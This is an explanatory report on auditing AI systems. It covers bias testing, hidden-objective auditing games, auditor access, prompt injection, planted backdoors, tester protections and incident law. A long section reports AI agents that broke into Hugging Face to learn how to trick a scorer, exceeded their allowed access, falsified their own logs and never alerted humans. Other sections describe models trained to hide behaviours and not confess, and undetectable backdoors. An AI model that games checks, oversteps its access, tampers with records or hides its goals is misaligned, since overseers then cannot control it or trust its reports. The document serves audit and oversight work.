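A steep slope shows that a model's decisions would change if it represented an applicant as more feminine or more masculine. Whether the model discriminates in use also depends on how strongly real applications signal gender. Similarly, the invented lender's fixed weight on postcodes produces a smaller gap in a less segregated city.

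The credit results suggest that the difference matters. For Llama, the gap fell from 4.26 points to 1.26 when the researchers included names that were only 90% one-sided. A lender that removed names might see an even smaller gap, unless other details, such as a job, revealed the applicant's gender. The steering figures are also on a slightly different scale from the others, because a slope measures the change from neutral to one end of the range, while the input tests compare women with men.

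Cyberey and colleagues say that their method reflects actual bias risks. A slope can indicate a risk, but it can't establish whether the system treated real people differently, which a court would want to know. It can still give an auditor a lead. The researchers used the steering result as a reason to try names, and the names produced evidence that anyone with black-box access could check. A flat slope gives an auditor some reassurance, but only if the steering vector really captures the concept. The method assumes that a model represents gender or race along a single straight line, which may be too simple.

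### Searching for a hidden objective

An auditor checking for gender bias knows what to look for. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic tested whether auditors could find a problem that nobody had described to them. Its researchers trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a second model that scores the chatbot's answers as a stand-in for human judgment. The chatbot in Anthropic's test exploited systematic errors in this kind of scoring and hid that it was doing so, according to *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, a later post by the test's organisers.

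*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. Goyal and colleagues describe the difference as one of access, since the teams that succeeded had the model's weights and training data, while the team that failed could only send queries. The result is striking, but the evidence is thin because only one team had restricted access, and it may have been less skilled or less lucky. The game also can't show whether the weights or the training data made the difference.

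The organisers later repeated the training on Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model, starting with invented documents that described 52 errors in reward models. They released the resulting model and its training data. Anthropic reports that black-box attempts to expose this model also failed, but the organisers didn't repeat the comparison between teams. In July 2025, *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* described an AI investigator that found the original model's hidden goal. The investigator could chat with the model, search data and inspect the model's internals, so its success doesn't show which kind of access mattered either.

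In a much larger comparison, Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or being secretly loyal to a country. They trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made up to ten guesses about its behaviour. The researchers gave the investigator one extra tool at a time and repeated every investigation 16 times.

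With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, a black-box one, raised this to 58.0%. It used a second AI model to write many varied opening texts, which the target model continued outside the usual chat format. Tools that read or altered the target's activations helped with some models but did worse overall than the best black-box tools. One that tried to steer the target towards honesty reduced the success rate to 22.3%.

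This comparison differs from the 2025 game in ways that may explain why their results seem to contradict each other. The investigator was a small language model rather than a team of experts, and it often failed to use what its tools revealed. None of the tools gave it the training data. The target's training also mattered. The best tool succeeded in over 80% of runs on models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions, but the gains largely disappeared on the hardest models, which had learned it from example conversations and had been trained more strongly not to confess.

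The winning black-box tools also required the investigator to control the exact text that the target received, including the markers that show who is speaking, and sometimes the first words of the target's reply. A company could grant this control without revealing any parameters. An auditor negotiating for "black-box access" should therefore ask for control over the raw input, because access through a customer's chat window would rule out the methods that worked best.

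### Giving access without handing over the model

Companies object that an auditor could leak their models. Casper and colleagues describe how technology, secure premises and contracts can reduce this risk. Each gives the company some influence over the audit.

A controlled interface keeps the model on the company's servers. The auditor sends in a test, such as a request to retrain the model on certain examples, and receives the results. In one proposed version, she gets complete access to a mock model and mock data, develops her tests on them, and then submits the tests to be run on the real model and data. Designing an interface that is flexible and secure is still difficult, because some combinations of the model's internal values would let her reconstruct its parameters.

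The auditor is less independent because the company runs the interface. The company decides which tests are possible, may see every query, and can learn what the auditor suspects before she has finished. It could also send back results from another model. An auditor can limit these risks by keeping some tests secret until the last moment, but an interface that resembles white-box access doesn't by itself let her verify the results.

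An auditor who works on site can run more flexible tests. She uses the model in a secure room at the company, so nothing needs to leave the building. Casper and colleagues compare this with nuclear inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, which has more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. Those inspectors work for an international agency, but an AI auditor may be there only because the company invited her. The company can then control her time, her equipment and what she takes away, as OpenAI did when it let three researchers investigate a security incident at its offices. Travel and security checks also limit how many auditors can take part. Goyal and colleagues describe a choice between a few embedded evaluators with deep access and a larger number of outsiders with less access but more independence.

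Either arrangement can include confidentiality terms. Financial auditors routinely see valuable secrets and are contractually responsible for leaks. Casper and colleagues point out that AI companies already accept a similar risk from their own staff, whom competitors regularly try to recruit. But a confidentiality clause can stop an auditor from publishing an embarrassing result, or from giving other researchers enough detail to check it. A better contract would protect parameters and personal data while guaranteeing the auditor's right to publish her conclusions and disclose the limits of her access.

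In US financial auditing, both the contract and outside rules protect the auditor's independence. The law restricts conflicts of interest, and a national oversight board sets standards that every registered auditor must follow. AI auditors mostly lack these outside rules, so they have to negotiate their independence with the company they are auditing.

Casper and colleagues suggest that companies should be able to object to particular requests and have someone rule on the objections. A regulator or court could let an auditor see the model's first layer under secure conditions, even if the company would rather show her only the model's decisions. If the company itself makes the ruling, it can refuse the access that would expose a switched answer and still advertise that it passed an external audit.

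## Testing for security weaknesses

An auditor with limited access to an AI system can often still measure differences in its results between groups of people. But to find a security weakness that appears on only one input, she needs to know where to look.

### What a security auditor looks for

Article 15 of the EU AI Act provides a starting list of weaknesses to test for. Once the Act's postponed duties apply, high-risk systems must reach an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, this includes measures against poisoned data and models, adversarial examples and breaches of confidentiality. One of the Act's recitals adds flaws in the IT systems underneath the model. Article 15's wording on inputs designed to cause a mistake probably also covers instructions hidden in documents, though it does not name them.

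The examples in the table are invented.

| Weakness | Example | Disclosure that helps an auditor | What an explanation of a decision adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafted inputs | An applicant adjusts her entries slightly until the lender approves her | The list of inputs, which of them the lender verifies, and the results of earlier attack tests | Which entries matter most, though this helps an attacker too |
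| Hidden instructions (prompt injection) | A CV contains text telling a language model to recommend the candidate | The system's architecture, including every document the model reads and what its output can trigger; logs of the full text it received | Little, because the model may give an ordinary reason, such as experience |
| Poisoned training data | Someone slips in false repayment records, so the model trusts anyone who names a certain employer | Data provenance: where each batch came from and who could change it | Nothing, unless the auditor has a decision that the false records affected |
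| Leaks of personal data | An outsider works out from a model's answers that a certain person's record was in the training data | The personal data used in training; logs that show unusual series of queries | Possibly a further leak, if it cites similar past applicants |
| Ordinary software flaws | An outdated library lets a stranger change scores after the model has produced them | A list of software components and versions; records of past incidents | A clue, if it does not match the decision |

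Explanations mostly go to people whose cases are unlikely to reveal security weaknesses. Lenders send them to applicants they refuse, but someone who cheats a lender usually wants an approval. An applicant who exploited the faulty debt field in the earlier example would get a loan and have no reason to ask why. If the lender computed and stored an explanation for every approval, an auditor could search for absurd ones, such as one showing that a large debt raised someone's score.

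Explanations could be more useful when an attacker wants a model to decide against someone else. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical company that sells a tax authority a fraud-detection model with a secret blacklist built in. A person on the list might notice that the reasons given for flagging her do not fit her tax return.

Disclosure helps most with ordinary software flaws. When researchers announce a flaw in a widely used library, anyone with the lender's component list can quickly check whether the lender uses the affected version. No public catalogue lists the flaws in the lender's own scoring model, so testers can use its architecture and input list only as a guide to what to test. Casper and colleagues consider access to the training data especially important in testing for poisoned data when a system has learned from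 the internet, where strangers can publish material that ends up in the training data.

An auditor should distinguish a provider's robustness tests from security tests. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) separates changes in a model's output that an adversary causes from those with natural causes, such as a shift in the population. A lender might test how its model would behave if a recession lowered everyone's income, but an auditor could not learn from the result how the model would behave if one applicant chose her entries to fool it.

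Compliance records can also lack detail. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15*, a compliance guide from a German research institute, includes yes/no questions such as whether the provider has completed and recorded its robustness test reports. A "yes" confirms that a test took place, but the auditor still needs to know what the testers tried.

### What a clean test proves

Suppose an auditor draws 3,000 applications at random, runs them through the lender's system and finds no failures. If the system failed on a share p of all applications, the chance of this clean result would be (1 − p)^3,000. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%, so she can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. For any large test without failures, a good approximation is

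upper limit on the failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of tests

A failure rate of 0.1% would mean 10,000 failures in ten million decisions. To lower the upper limit on that rate to one in a million, an auditor would need about three million tests with no failures.

These figures apply only to inputs drawn at random, so they do not cover attacks. If 500 people learned what to type in the debt field, the lender would make 500 bad loans. That is 0.005% of ten million decisions, far below the auditor's limit of 0.1%, but at €10,000 each the loans would put €5 million at risk.

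A security auditor learns more by deliberately searching for failures, preferably with white-box access. Casper and colleagues argue that a system that withstands white-box attacks deserves more confidence than one that has faced only black-box attacks. An unsuccessful search means that particular testers found nothing with the tools and time they had. It does not yield a failure rate, so an audit report should state what the testers tried, how long they spent and what access they had.

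### Weaknesses that someone planted

Deliberately planted weaknesses can be even harder to find. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest developer can plant some weaknesses that no efficient test will detect.

It may still be possible to remove a weakness without detecting it. In their 2024 paper, Goldwasser and colleagues compare this to washing one's hands, which removes unseen germs and does no harm if there are none. Their methods compute the answer for one case from the model's answers to other, randomly chosen cases.

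The lender's formula shows the basic idea. Suppose the lender bought its model from a company it does not trust, and creditworthiness actually follows a weighted sum. An applicant has income 0.5, debt 0.2 and postcode index 0.6. The lender submits two invented applicants whose values add up to hers, such as (1.0, −0.3, 0.2) and (−0.5, 0.5, 0.4). They score 1.9 and −2.3, which add up to her correct score of −0.4. The model never receives her actual application, so a weakness triggered by some peculiarity in it has no effect. The lender can repeat this with other random pairs in case one of the invented applicants triggers the weakness.

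The methods need only black-box access, so a deployer could use them even if the provider disclosed nothing. But they require the true answers to follow a fairly simple pattern, such as a weighted sum or a polynomial, and Goldwasser and colleagues show that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Few people would claim that the quality of job candidates follows a weighted sum. Where the pattern is very simple, a lender might be better off training its own model, and the researchers acknowledge that removal is useful only if it takes fewer resources than training a new one. They describe their results as preliminary evidence that such techniques could eventually protect real systems.

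Weaknesses that an attacker plants only through the labels on training data are easier to uncover. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proves that a defender with white-box access can reconstruct the hidden condition that triggers such a weakness, given as many labelled examples as the attacker used. The defender's copy of the model can learn the condition through the same training procedure as the original. In experiments on four language models, Kaneko found no weakness that both worked for the attacker and resisted reconstruction.

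However, the defender first has to get those examples, and white-box access does not supply them. Kaneko expects them to come from security tests and investigations of past attacks. An auditor with good incident records could therefore use this result, but one with only the model might not even know there was something to reconstruct.

### Reporting exploited weaknesses

Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers in the EU to report some of this information, namely actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents in their digital products (NCSC Ireland, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026). Before then, companies' disclosure of vulnerabilities was mostly voluntary, according to *Get Ready* (Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, 2026). The Act's full security requirements take effect in December 2027.

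Manufacturers file their reports through an online platform run by the EU's cybersecurity agency, as described in ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)*. They must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72, according to itcko's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). The reports go to the agency and to national response teams, not to the public. The European Commission has issued rules on when a national team may hold back a report it would normally pass on through the platform.

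This reporting duty gives an outside auditor little direct help. She cannot read the reports, and the duty does not apply to a weakness that a tester has found but nobody has exploited. It covers products on the market, so a lender that built a scoring model only for its own use would probably have nothing to report. Even for a hiring product on sale, people may disagree about whether a CV with hidden instructions exploits a vulnerability or merely misleads the model.

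The reports could still help an auditor indirectly. A response team that receives similar reports from several manufacturers can warn others about a shared component, and if an authority appointed the auditor, it can tell her which weaknesses attackers are already using.

### Legal protection for outside testers

An auditor hired by the lender has permission to attack its system, but one who tests it uninvited may be breaking the law or a contract. *The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research* (Pisaniello, Park and Thomas, 2026) reports on interviews with dozens of researchers in the United States and the United Kingdom. Some had abandoned projects for fear of legal trouble. Others had found weaknesses and told nobody, and one of them was offered a large sum to hand over the findings and promise to keep quiet. The study is qualitative, so it does not show how common these experiences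 are.

The interviewees mentioned contract law as a source of risk more often than anti-hacking laws. Many services forbid independent testing in their terms of use. Stanford HAI, a university institute for AI research, has criticised leading AI companies for terms that prohibit outside research on safety and trustworthiness. A researcher who submits invented CVs to a commercial model might therefore breach its terms without bypassing any security protection.

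Since 2022, the US Justice Department has told federal prosecutors they should decline to prosecute good-faith security research under the main anti-hacking law. Researchers cannot enforce this charging policy in court. Companies can also still sue, as NextJenSecurity's *Accepted Practices for Good-Faith Security Research* (2026) points out. The policy may not cover all AI research, according to a HackerOne executive quoted in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*.

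American copyright law generally forbids bypassing technical locks, with a temporary exemption for good-faith security research. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy believes that the ban probably still applies to AI research with other purposes. A researcher who bypasses a lock may therefore be protected when looking for a security flaw but not when looking for racial bias.

*What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*, an August 2026 review by the disclosure advocates disclose.io, examined ten state bills on advanced AI, four of which had become law. None made researchers liable, but none contained a safe harbour, meaning a guarantee that researchers who stay within set limits will not be liable. disclose.io is concerned that developers will respond to the bills by making their models refuse more requests from security testers, as commercial models had already done during the investigation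 of the Hugging Face break-in. It acknowledges that it is inferring this effect.

Legal protection for security researchers varies across Europe. Belgium, Malta, the Netherlands and Portugal have passed laws that protect them within certain limits, according to NextJenSecurity, and a recital of the Cyber Resilience Act urges other member states to address the legal risks researchers face. Germany's justice ministry drafted similar protections in November 2024, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Portugal Revises Cybercrime Law to Protect Security Researchers*, but the country's informatics society, the Gesellschaft für Informatik, was still calling for reform in its 2026 announcement *Zeit zu handeln*.

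As of May 2026, the British government's plan to reform cybercrime law would protect only people who scan internet-connected systems, according to The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*. They would have to stop as soon as they found a weakness, without confirming that it was real, although system owners routinely ask for proof. They would also need to be British nationals with an accreditation that only about 300 people hold, or 0.4% of those employed in the sector. The government worries that a broader defence would give criminals legal cover. The plan would probably not protect even an accredited researcher who tests how a lender's model responds to crafted applications, since that is not scanning.

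Companies can themselves permit outsiders to test their AI systems. In January 2026 HackerOne, a platform through which companies pay outsiders for finding security flaws, introduced a voluntary safe harbour for AI research. Participating companies promise not to sue or report good-faith researchers, even for bypassing an AI system's protections. HackerOne's definition of this research covers testing for an "unintended outcome" as well as a vulnerability, so the safe harbour could also protect a bias audit. It applies only to companies that sign up, which those with something to hide are unlikely to do.

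### Secrecy and open scrutiny

Companies have a good reason to keep an unrepaired weakness secret, but attackers can still find it. Casper and colleagues report that some of the most effective attacks on closed language models came from work on openly available ones. Pisaniello and colleagues add that AI tools have made it much faster to find vulnerabilities. If honest testers keep quiet for legal reasons, the company may learn of a weakness only after someone has exploited it.

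Under Kerckhoffs's principle, cryptographers design systems on the assumption that an opponent knows everything except the secret key. They favor open scrutiny because a design that is safe only while nobody reads it is fragile. The principle fits AI models less well because they may have no separate key to keep secret. If a lender publishes its loan-approval formula, the formula itself shows applicants which small changes would get them approved. Openness may therefore expose a model's weaknesses long before anyone fixes them.

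Coordinated disclosure is a compromise in which the researcher reports the weakness privately to the manufacturer or a government body, allows time for a repair, and then publishes. NextJenSecurity advises researchers to set the publication date according to how severe the weakness is, how hard it is to fix and whether they can leave out some details. Researchers may appear to be acting in bad faith if they allow too little time, but the manufacturer may delay if they allow too much. Under its policy, Anthropic accepts that researchers may publish their findings but asks them to coordinate the timing, according to CyberScoop.

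This works best when the manufacturer can fully repair the flaw. Replacing a faulty library usually removes it, but Casper and colleagues warn that retraining a model on the inputs that fooled it may leave the underlying problem in place. A deadline might then pass while similar inputs still work. In such cases the researcher could reasonably publish the existence and severity of the weakness and share the working inputs only with people who can help fix it.

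The security risk is therefore a strong reason to delay or restrict the release of exact details, but it does little to justify hiding everything else. The lender could disclose who tested its system, what access they had, how many serious weaknesses they found and how long the repairs took, without revealing what an attacker would type in the debt field. The case for publishing a list of software components is less clear, since attackers can look up known flaws in them as easily as auditors can. Giving the list only to customers and appointed auditors would avoid most of that risk.

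Coordinated disclosure can also leave customers uninformed. NextJenSecurity advises against reporting a weakness first to the organisations that use the product, because the manufacturer normally has to fix it. An employer may therefore keep rejecting candidates with a hiring tool that its maker already knows can be manipulated. Without describing the attack, the maker could at least tell employers to have a person check the tool's recommendations until the weakness is fixed.

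## Investigating a security incident from outside

After an attack, an outside investigator has to work out what happened and why, mostly from records held by the company under investigation. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI then voluntarily let three outside researchers examine what its agents had done.

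### The attack

An agent is a language model that can run commands and use other software to complete a task. OpenAI was measuring its agents' hacking skills with ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must break into a program through a specified flaw and retrieve a secret code as proof. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) write that an estimated 30–40% of the programs were impossible to break into in the intended way.

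OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but some of them, mostly those with impossible tasks, found they could leave messages for one another on a server that supplied them with software. About 1,200 agents used the server this way, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the attacking agents ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released. According to OpenAI, the agents used login credentials they had found on the public internet and downloaded four private code repositories.

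OpenAI did not realise for about a week that its agents were responsible. When Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. On 19 July an alert about activity inside OpenAI's systems led staff to investigate, and the next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

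### Six days at OpenAI

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions:

1. Which models took part?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
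6. Did they collaborate?
7. Did the benchmark contribute to their behaviour?

OpenAI requested the last question. The researchers planned to spend two days at its offices, but OpenAI invited them back twice when they reported gaps in the data.

| Visit | Agent transcripts available | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 at first, then about 200 more | Too uncertain about the data for confident conclusions |
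| 5–6 August | The same 285 or so | The transcripts turned out to contain a minority of the relevant activity |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | A nearly complete set, which substantially changed the report |

The researchers also had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. To check whether the transcripts were complete, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. On the second visit, 15 of these messages concerned the attack, and the researchers could find the author of only three. OpenAI, which had chosen the transcripts by searching for signs of intrusion, repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered about 30% of the relevant activity.

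For the third visit, OpenAI ran a simpler search for any agent that had used the board. The researchers drew a new sample of 100 messages and found a definite or likely author for 99, so they could be 95% confident that the agents in the set had written at least about 95% of the messages. An auditor could similarly check a lender's records by collecting refusal letters from applicants and looking for each refusal in the records.

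However, the check covered only one message board, and the agents also exchanged information elsewhere, including on outside services. OpenAI estimated that the main board carried at least 95% of the unauthorised messages sent through its software server, but Wijk and colleagues did not investigate that figure carefully.

### AI agents read most of the evidence

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). Even if the 1,300 transcripts averaged only a million tokens each, or about 750,000 words, one person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 30 years of full-time work to read them all. The researchers therefore had AI agents do most of the analysis, using about $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI.

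These agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and made serious mistakes. One left out a large amount of data when preparing an early chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. A third described how an agent in the attack had submitted malicious code under a harmless-looking title, but did not make clear that this was deceptive. The researchers checked what they could by hand and expect other errors remain.

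The researchers also mainly used GPT-5.6 Sol for the analysis, which was awkward because it was one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They noticed no deliberate lies but were not confident that they would have caught one. Using another developer's model for part of the work would have given them a partial check, since two unrelated models are less likely to share biases.

The investigators had many of the logs that come with outside-the-box access, but they did not have even black-box access to the internal model behind most of the attack, so they could not send it queries. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model, and said that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators therefore could not rerun a task with different instructions to see whether the agents behaved better.

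### What the investigation added

According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI had already described the message board at a security conference on 5 August. The outside report, published on 26 August, added the numbers of agents and messages and gave a different account of the motive.

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it. News reports had commonly said that the agents wanted to steal the benchmark's answers, but within hours of setting up the board, they had already worked out how to generate the secret codes. They believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any code obtained in the wrong way. As far as the researchers could tell, OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the agents could have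 submitted the codes and passed.

The evidence for this motive is weaker than the evidence for the number of messages. An AI analyst read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and found that 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in finding solutions or other agents' attempts. It judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60% of them. The researchers did not have time to check these classifications closely. The analysis also relied on the agents' written reasoning, which can omit the real cause of a decision, as Karvonen and Marks found in their hiring tests.

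The agents often wrote that the attack went beyond their task, and a few held back from particular steps for ethical reasons. But an automated search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did. An outsider could hardly have learned this without the transcripts, because Hugging Face's own records could show what the agents did to its systems but not what they considered doing.

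### Logs as evidence

In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified the record of their own actions, and an earlier automated search for deception had missed it. The researchers found only small-scale tests of falsification, but more skilful forgery would also be harder to find. Logs therefore need protection from tampering before an investigator can treat them as evidence.

The most important protection is to keep logs where the system they describe cannot write to or delete them. The company should also copy them promptly. By the time OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, agents had gained administrator permissions on the system that held it. The researchers thought it unlikely that agents had deleted or changed messages, but could not rule it out. The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, so the researchers had to estimate when each one happened.

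Another organization's records provide a further check. OpenAI reports that Hugging Face, in its own response to the attack, had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI's staff found. Hugging Face had also found the address of OpenAI's software server and the outside account that the agents used for storage. An agent that could change OpenAI's logs would have had to change Hugging Face's as well to hide the connection.

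Most audits have no second set of records to check the first against. If a lender's scoring system can edit its own log, an auditor who reads the log learns only what the system recorded about itself. A law that requires companies to keep logs should also require them to protect those logs from the systems being logged.

### What lay outside the scope

OpenAI set the investigation period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts were from 7 July or later. The agreement excluded several subjects that a security auditor would want to examine, including how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, the extent of the damage, and OpenAI's response and planned repairs. It also excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether it was part of a wider pattern.

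These limits matter because OpenAI's own report describes several early warnings. In May, an internal team noticed agents exchanging messages through the same software server, as well as forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test whose agents were using an improvised message board. The staff on duty advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after the server failed, staff found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it. They took it offline and added new protections, but OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and agents started the new board a day later.

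OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some early signals. It was frank to publish these details, but outsiders have only its word that the account is complete. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before it was published, and checking it was outside their scope. OpenAI had hired the security company CrowdStrike to help validate its main findings, but CrowdStrike worked as OpenAI's adviser. Forlini notes that OpenAI did not publish the exact prompt it had given the agents.

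The investigation therefore showed what the agents did and, less certainly, why. It could not show whether OpenAI had taken reasonable care, which is probably what a regulator or an injured company would ask first.

### Was it independent?

METR took no payment for the investigation, and OpenAI agreed from the start that the researchers could describe its scope and terms. But OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, compared with more than 100 in the private version of the report, and removed some details of how it had trained and used the internal model. It also commented on the report's emphasis and tone, and the researchers made some changes in response. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, other than what they disclose in the report.

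Wijk and colleagues are unusually open about their incentives. METR depends on good relationships with AI companies, and the researchers worried that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. They admit that these concerns affected their judgment calls when drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, though they stand by their substantive claims.

Critics objected to calling such an investigation independent. OpenAI chose the period, supplied the evidence and could cut the text, and METR's access to future incidents depends on OpenAI's goodwill. In their view, the company got the good publicity of an outside investigation without the scrutiny. The researchers argue that early, voluntary access "sets an excellent precedent", and note that OpenAI shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and kept supplying data after they reported gaps.

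The critics are right that the arrangement was much less independent than an air accident investigation is expected to be. But the report contains findings that were embarrassing to OpenAI, and without the researchers the public would have had only the company's version. The admission about incentives mostly affects how to interpret what the report leaves out. A reader can reasonably trust its specific numbers, within their stated limits, while giving little weight to the absence of criticism of OpenAI's conduct, since that was outside the researchers' scope.

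### What the law required

California already had a law on serious AI incidents, SB 53, but a state official said that the attack fell outside its reporting duty. As reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the law makes developers of the largest general-purpose models report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The definition covers four situations:

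- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's parameters, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This counts only if it happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

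Nobody has reported a death or injury from the attack on Hugging Face, so the best argument for a duty to report is based on deception. The agents reasoned about how to get past OpenAI's automated security checks, and ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking, not deception. But OpenAI could argue that the behaviour did not show a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

At a hearing on 10 August, two weeks before the two detailed reports appeared, a deputy director of the Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. LawAI, which publishes legal commentary on AI, considers it "far from clear" whether the attack triggered a reporting duty under the laws of California, New York or Illinois. OpenAI later asked California to strengthen its law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen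 the AI law it once fought*.

The public would have learned little even from a mandatory report. Such a report must include only the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it was connected with the company's internal use of a model. California exempts these reports from public records requests, though from 2027 the state will publish a yearly summary without company names. SB 53 makes large developers describe how they use outside assessors but does not require an audit.

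Illinois went further with SB 315, which the governor signed days before the attack. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), it was the first state to require independent audits of these developers. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits begin a year later. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets a shorter reporting deadline than California's, 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe a critical safety incident has occurred. But it copies California's definition of such an incident, so a similar attack in 2027 could go unreported in Illinois too.

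The table compares the voluntary investigation with the duties in the two laws.

| | METR and Redwood's investigation | Incident report under SB 53 | Yearly audit under SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | OpenAI's agreement | A critical safety incident | The calendar, from 2028 |
| What it covers | Seven questions about the agents and the benchmark | A short description of the incident | Compliance with the law's safety duties and the developer's own safety framework |
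| An outsider's access | The data and staff that OpenAI made available | None | All materials reasonably necessary for the audit |
| Financial independence | No fee, but free computing credit | Not applicable | The developer pays, but not according to the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other |
| What the public sees | A report after OpenAI's redactions | A yearly summary without names | A summary and a redacted report within 30 days |

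An Illinois auditor could ask questions that OpenAI's agreement with METR and Redwood excluded. Developers must publish a framework that explains how they respond to critical safety incidents and manage the risk that a model used internally will get around oversight. The auditor must say whether the developer has substantially complied with these duties and assess its internal controls. If a similar warning came in 2028, the auditor could ask for records showing who decided to let the test continue and whether that decision followed the framework.

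But the developer writes the framework, so the auditor would largely be judging the developer against its own promises. The law gives her access to "materials" but does not clearly entitle her to test a model. The developer may make her work on its premises and restrict her notes, much as OpenAI could control what left its offices. It may also redact the published report to protect trade secrets or security, though it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. The version it sends to the attorney general is also redacted.

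Only the attorney general can enforce the law. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026). These fines are small for companies with annual revenue above $500 million, the law's threshold for a large developer, but a published finding of non-compliance could harm them more by reducing trust.

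### Who may call themselves an auditor

Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but AI auditing has few of these. California has started to address this with two laws passed in 2026. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* explains that SB 813 asks a state agency to convene working groups on standards and procedures for organisations that verify AI developers' compliance. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, testified at hearings on the California bills.

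A register could help companies and courts reject unqualified auditors. It could also cause trouble for journalists and academics who test systems uninvited, depending on how the state defines an audit. The researchers who searched for New York City's published bias audits, for instance, were not selling a service.

Virginia is at an earlier stage. Its HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study the licensing of independent AI auditors and recommend a law, which legislators may consider in early 2027.

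In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the attack, and the lawsuit may reveal more about the company's conduct before any of these measures produces an audit. If the case reaches the exchange of evidence, the state's lawyers could ask for internal messages about the June alert and question the staff who let the test continue. OpenAI could no longer decide alone which questions were in scope, although a judge might keep some of the answers confidential.

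## Checking that the audited system is the one in use

An organisation can show an auditor a different system, or different explanations, from those the public gets. Goyal and colleagues found that an auditor who sees only a model's decisions may be unable to tell substituted answers from honest ones. A useful check must therefore rely on something the organisation does not control or can no longer change.

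Discrepancies have occurred in practice, though they need not be deliberate. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot et al., 2025) mentions two cases involving Meta. Scientists found inconsistencies in data the company had given them through the Social Science One programme. Critics later pointed to differences in how Facebook's recommendation algorithm behaved before and during a study with outside researchers.

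### Comparing audit answers with real decisions

The simplest check is to ask real applicants for their applications and the lender's decisions, submit the same applications to the audited system, and compare the decisions. If the audited system would decide 5% of applications differently from the live one, an auditor who submits 59 has a 95% chance of finding at least one difference.

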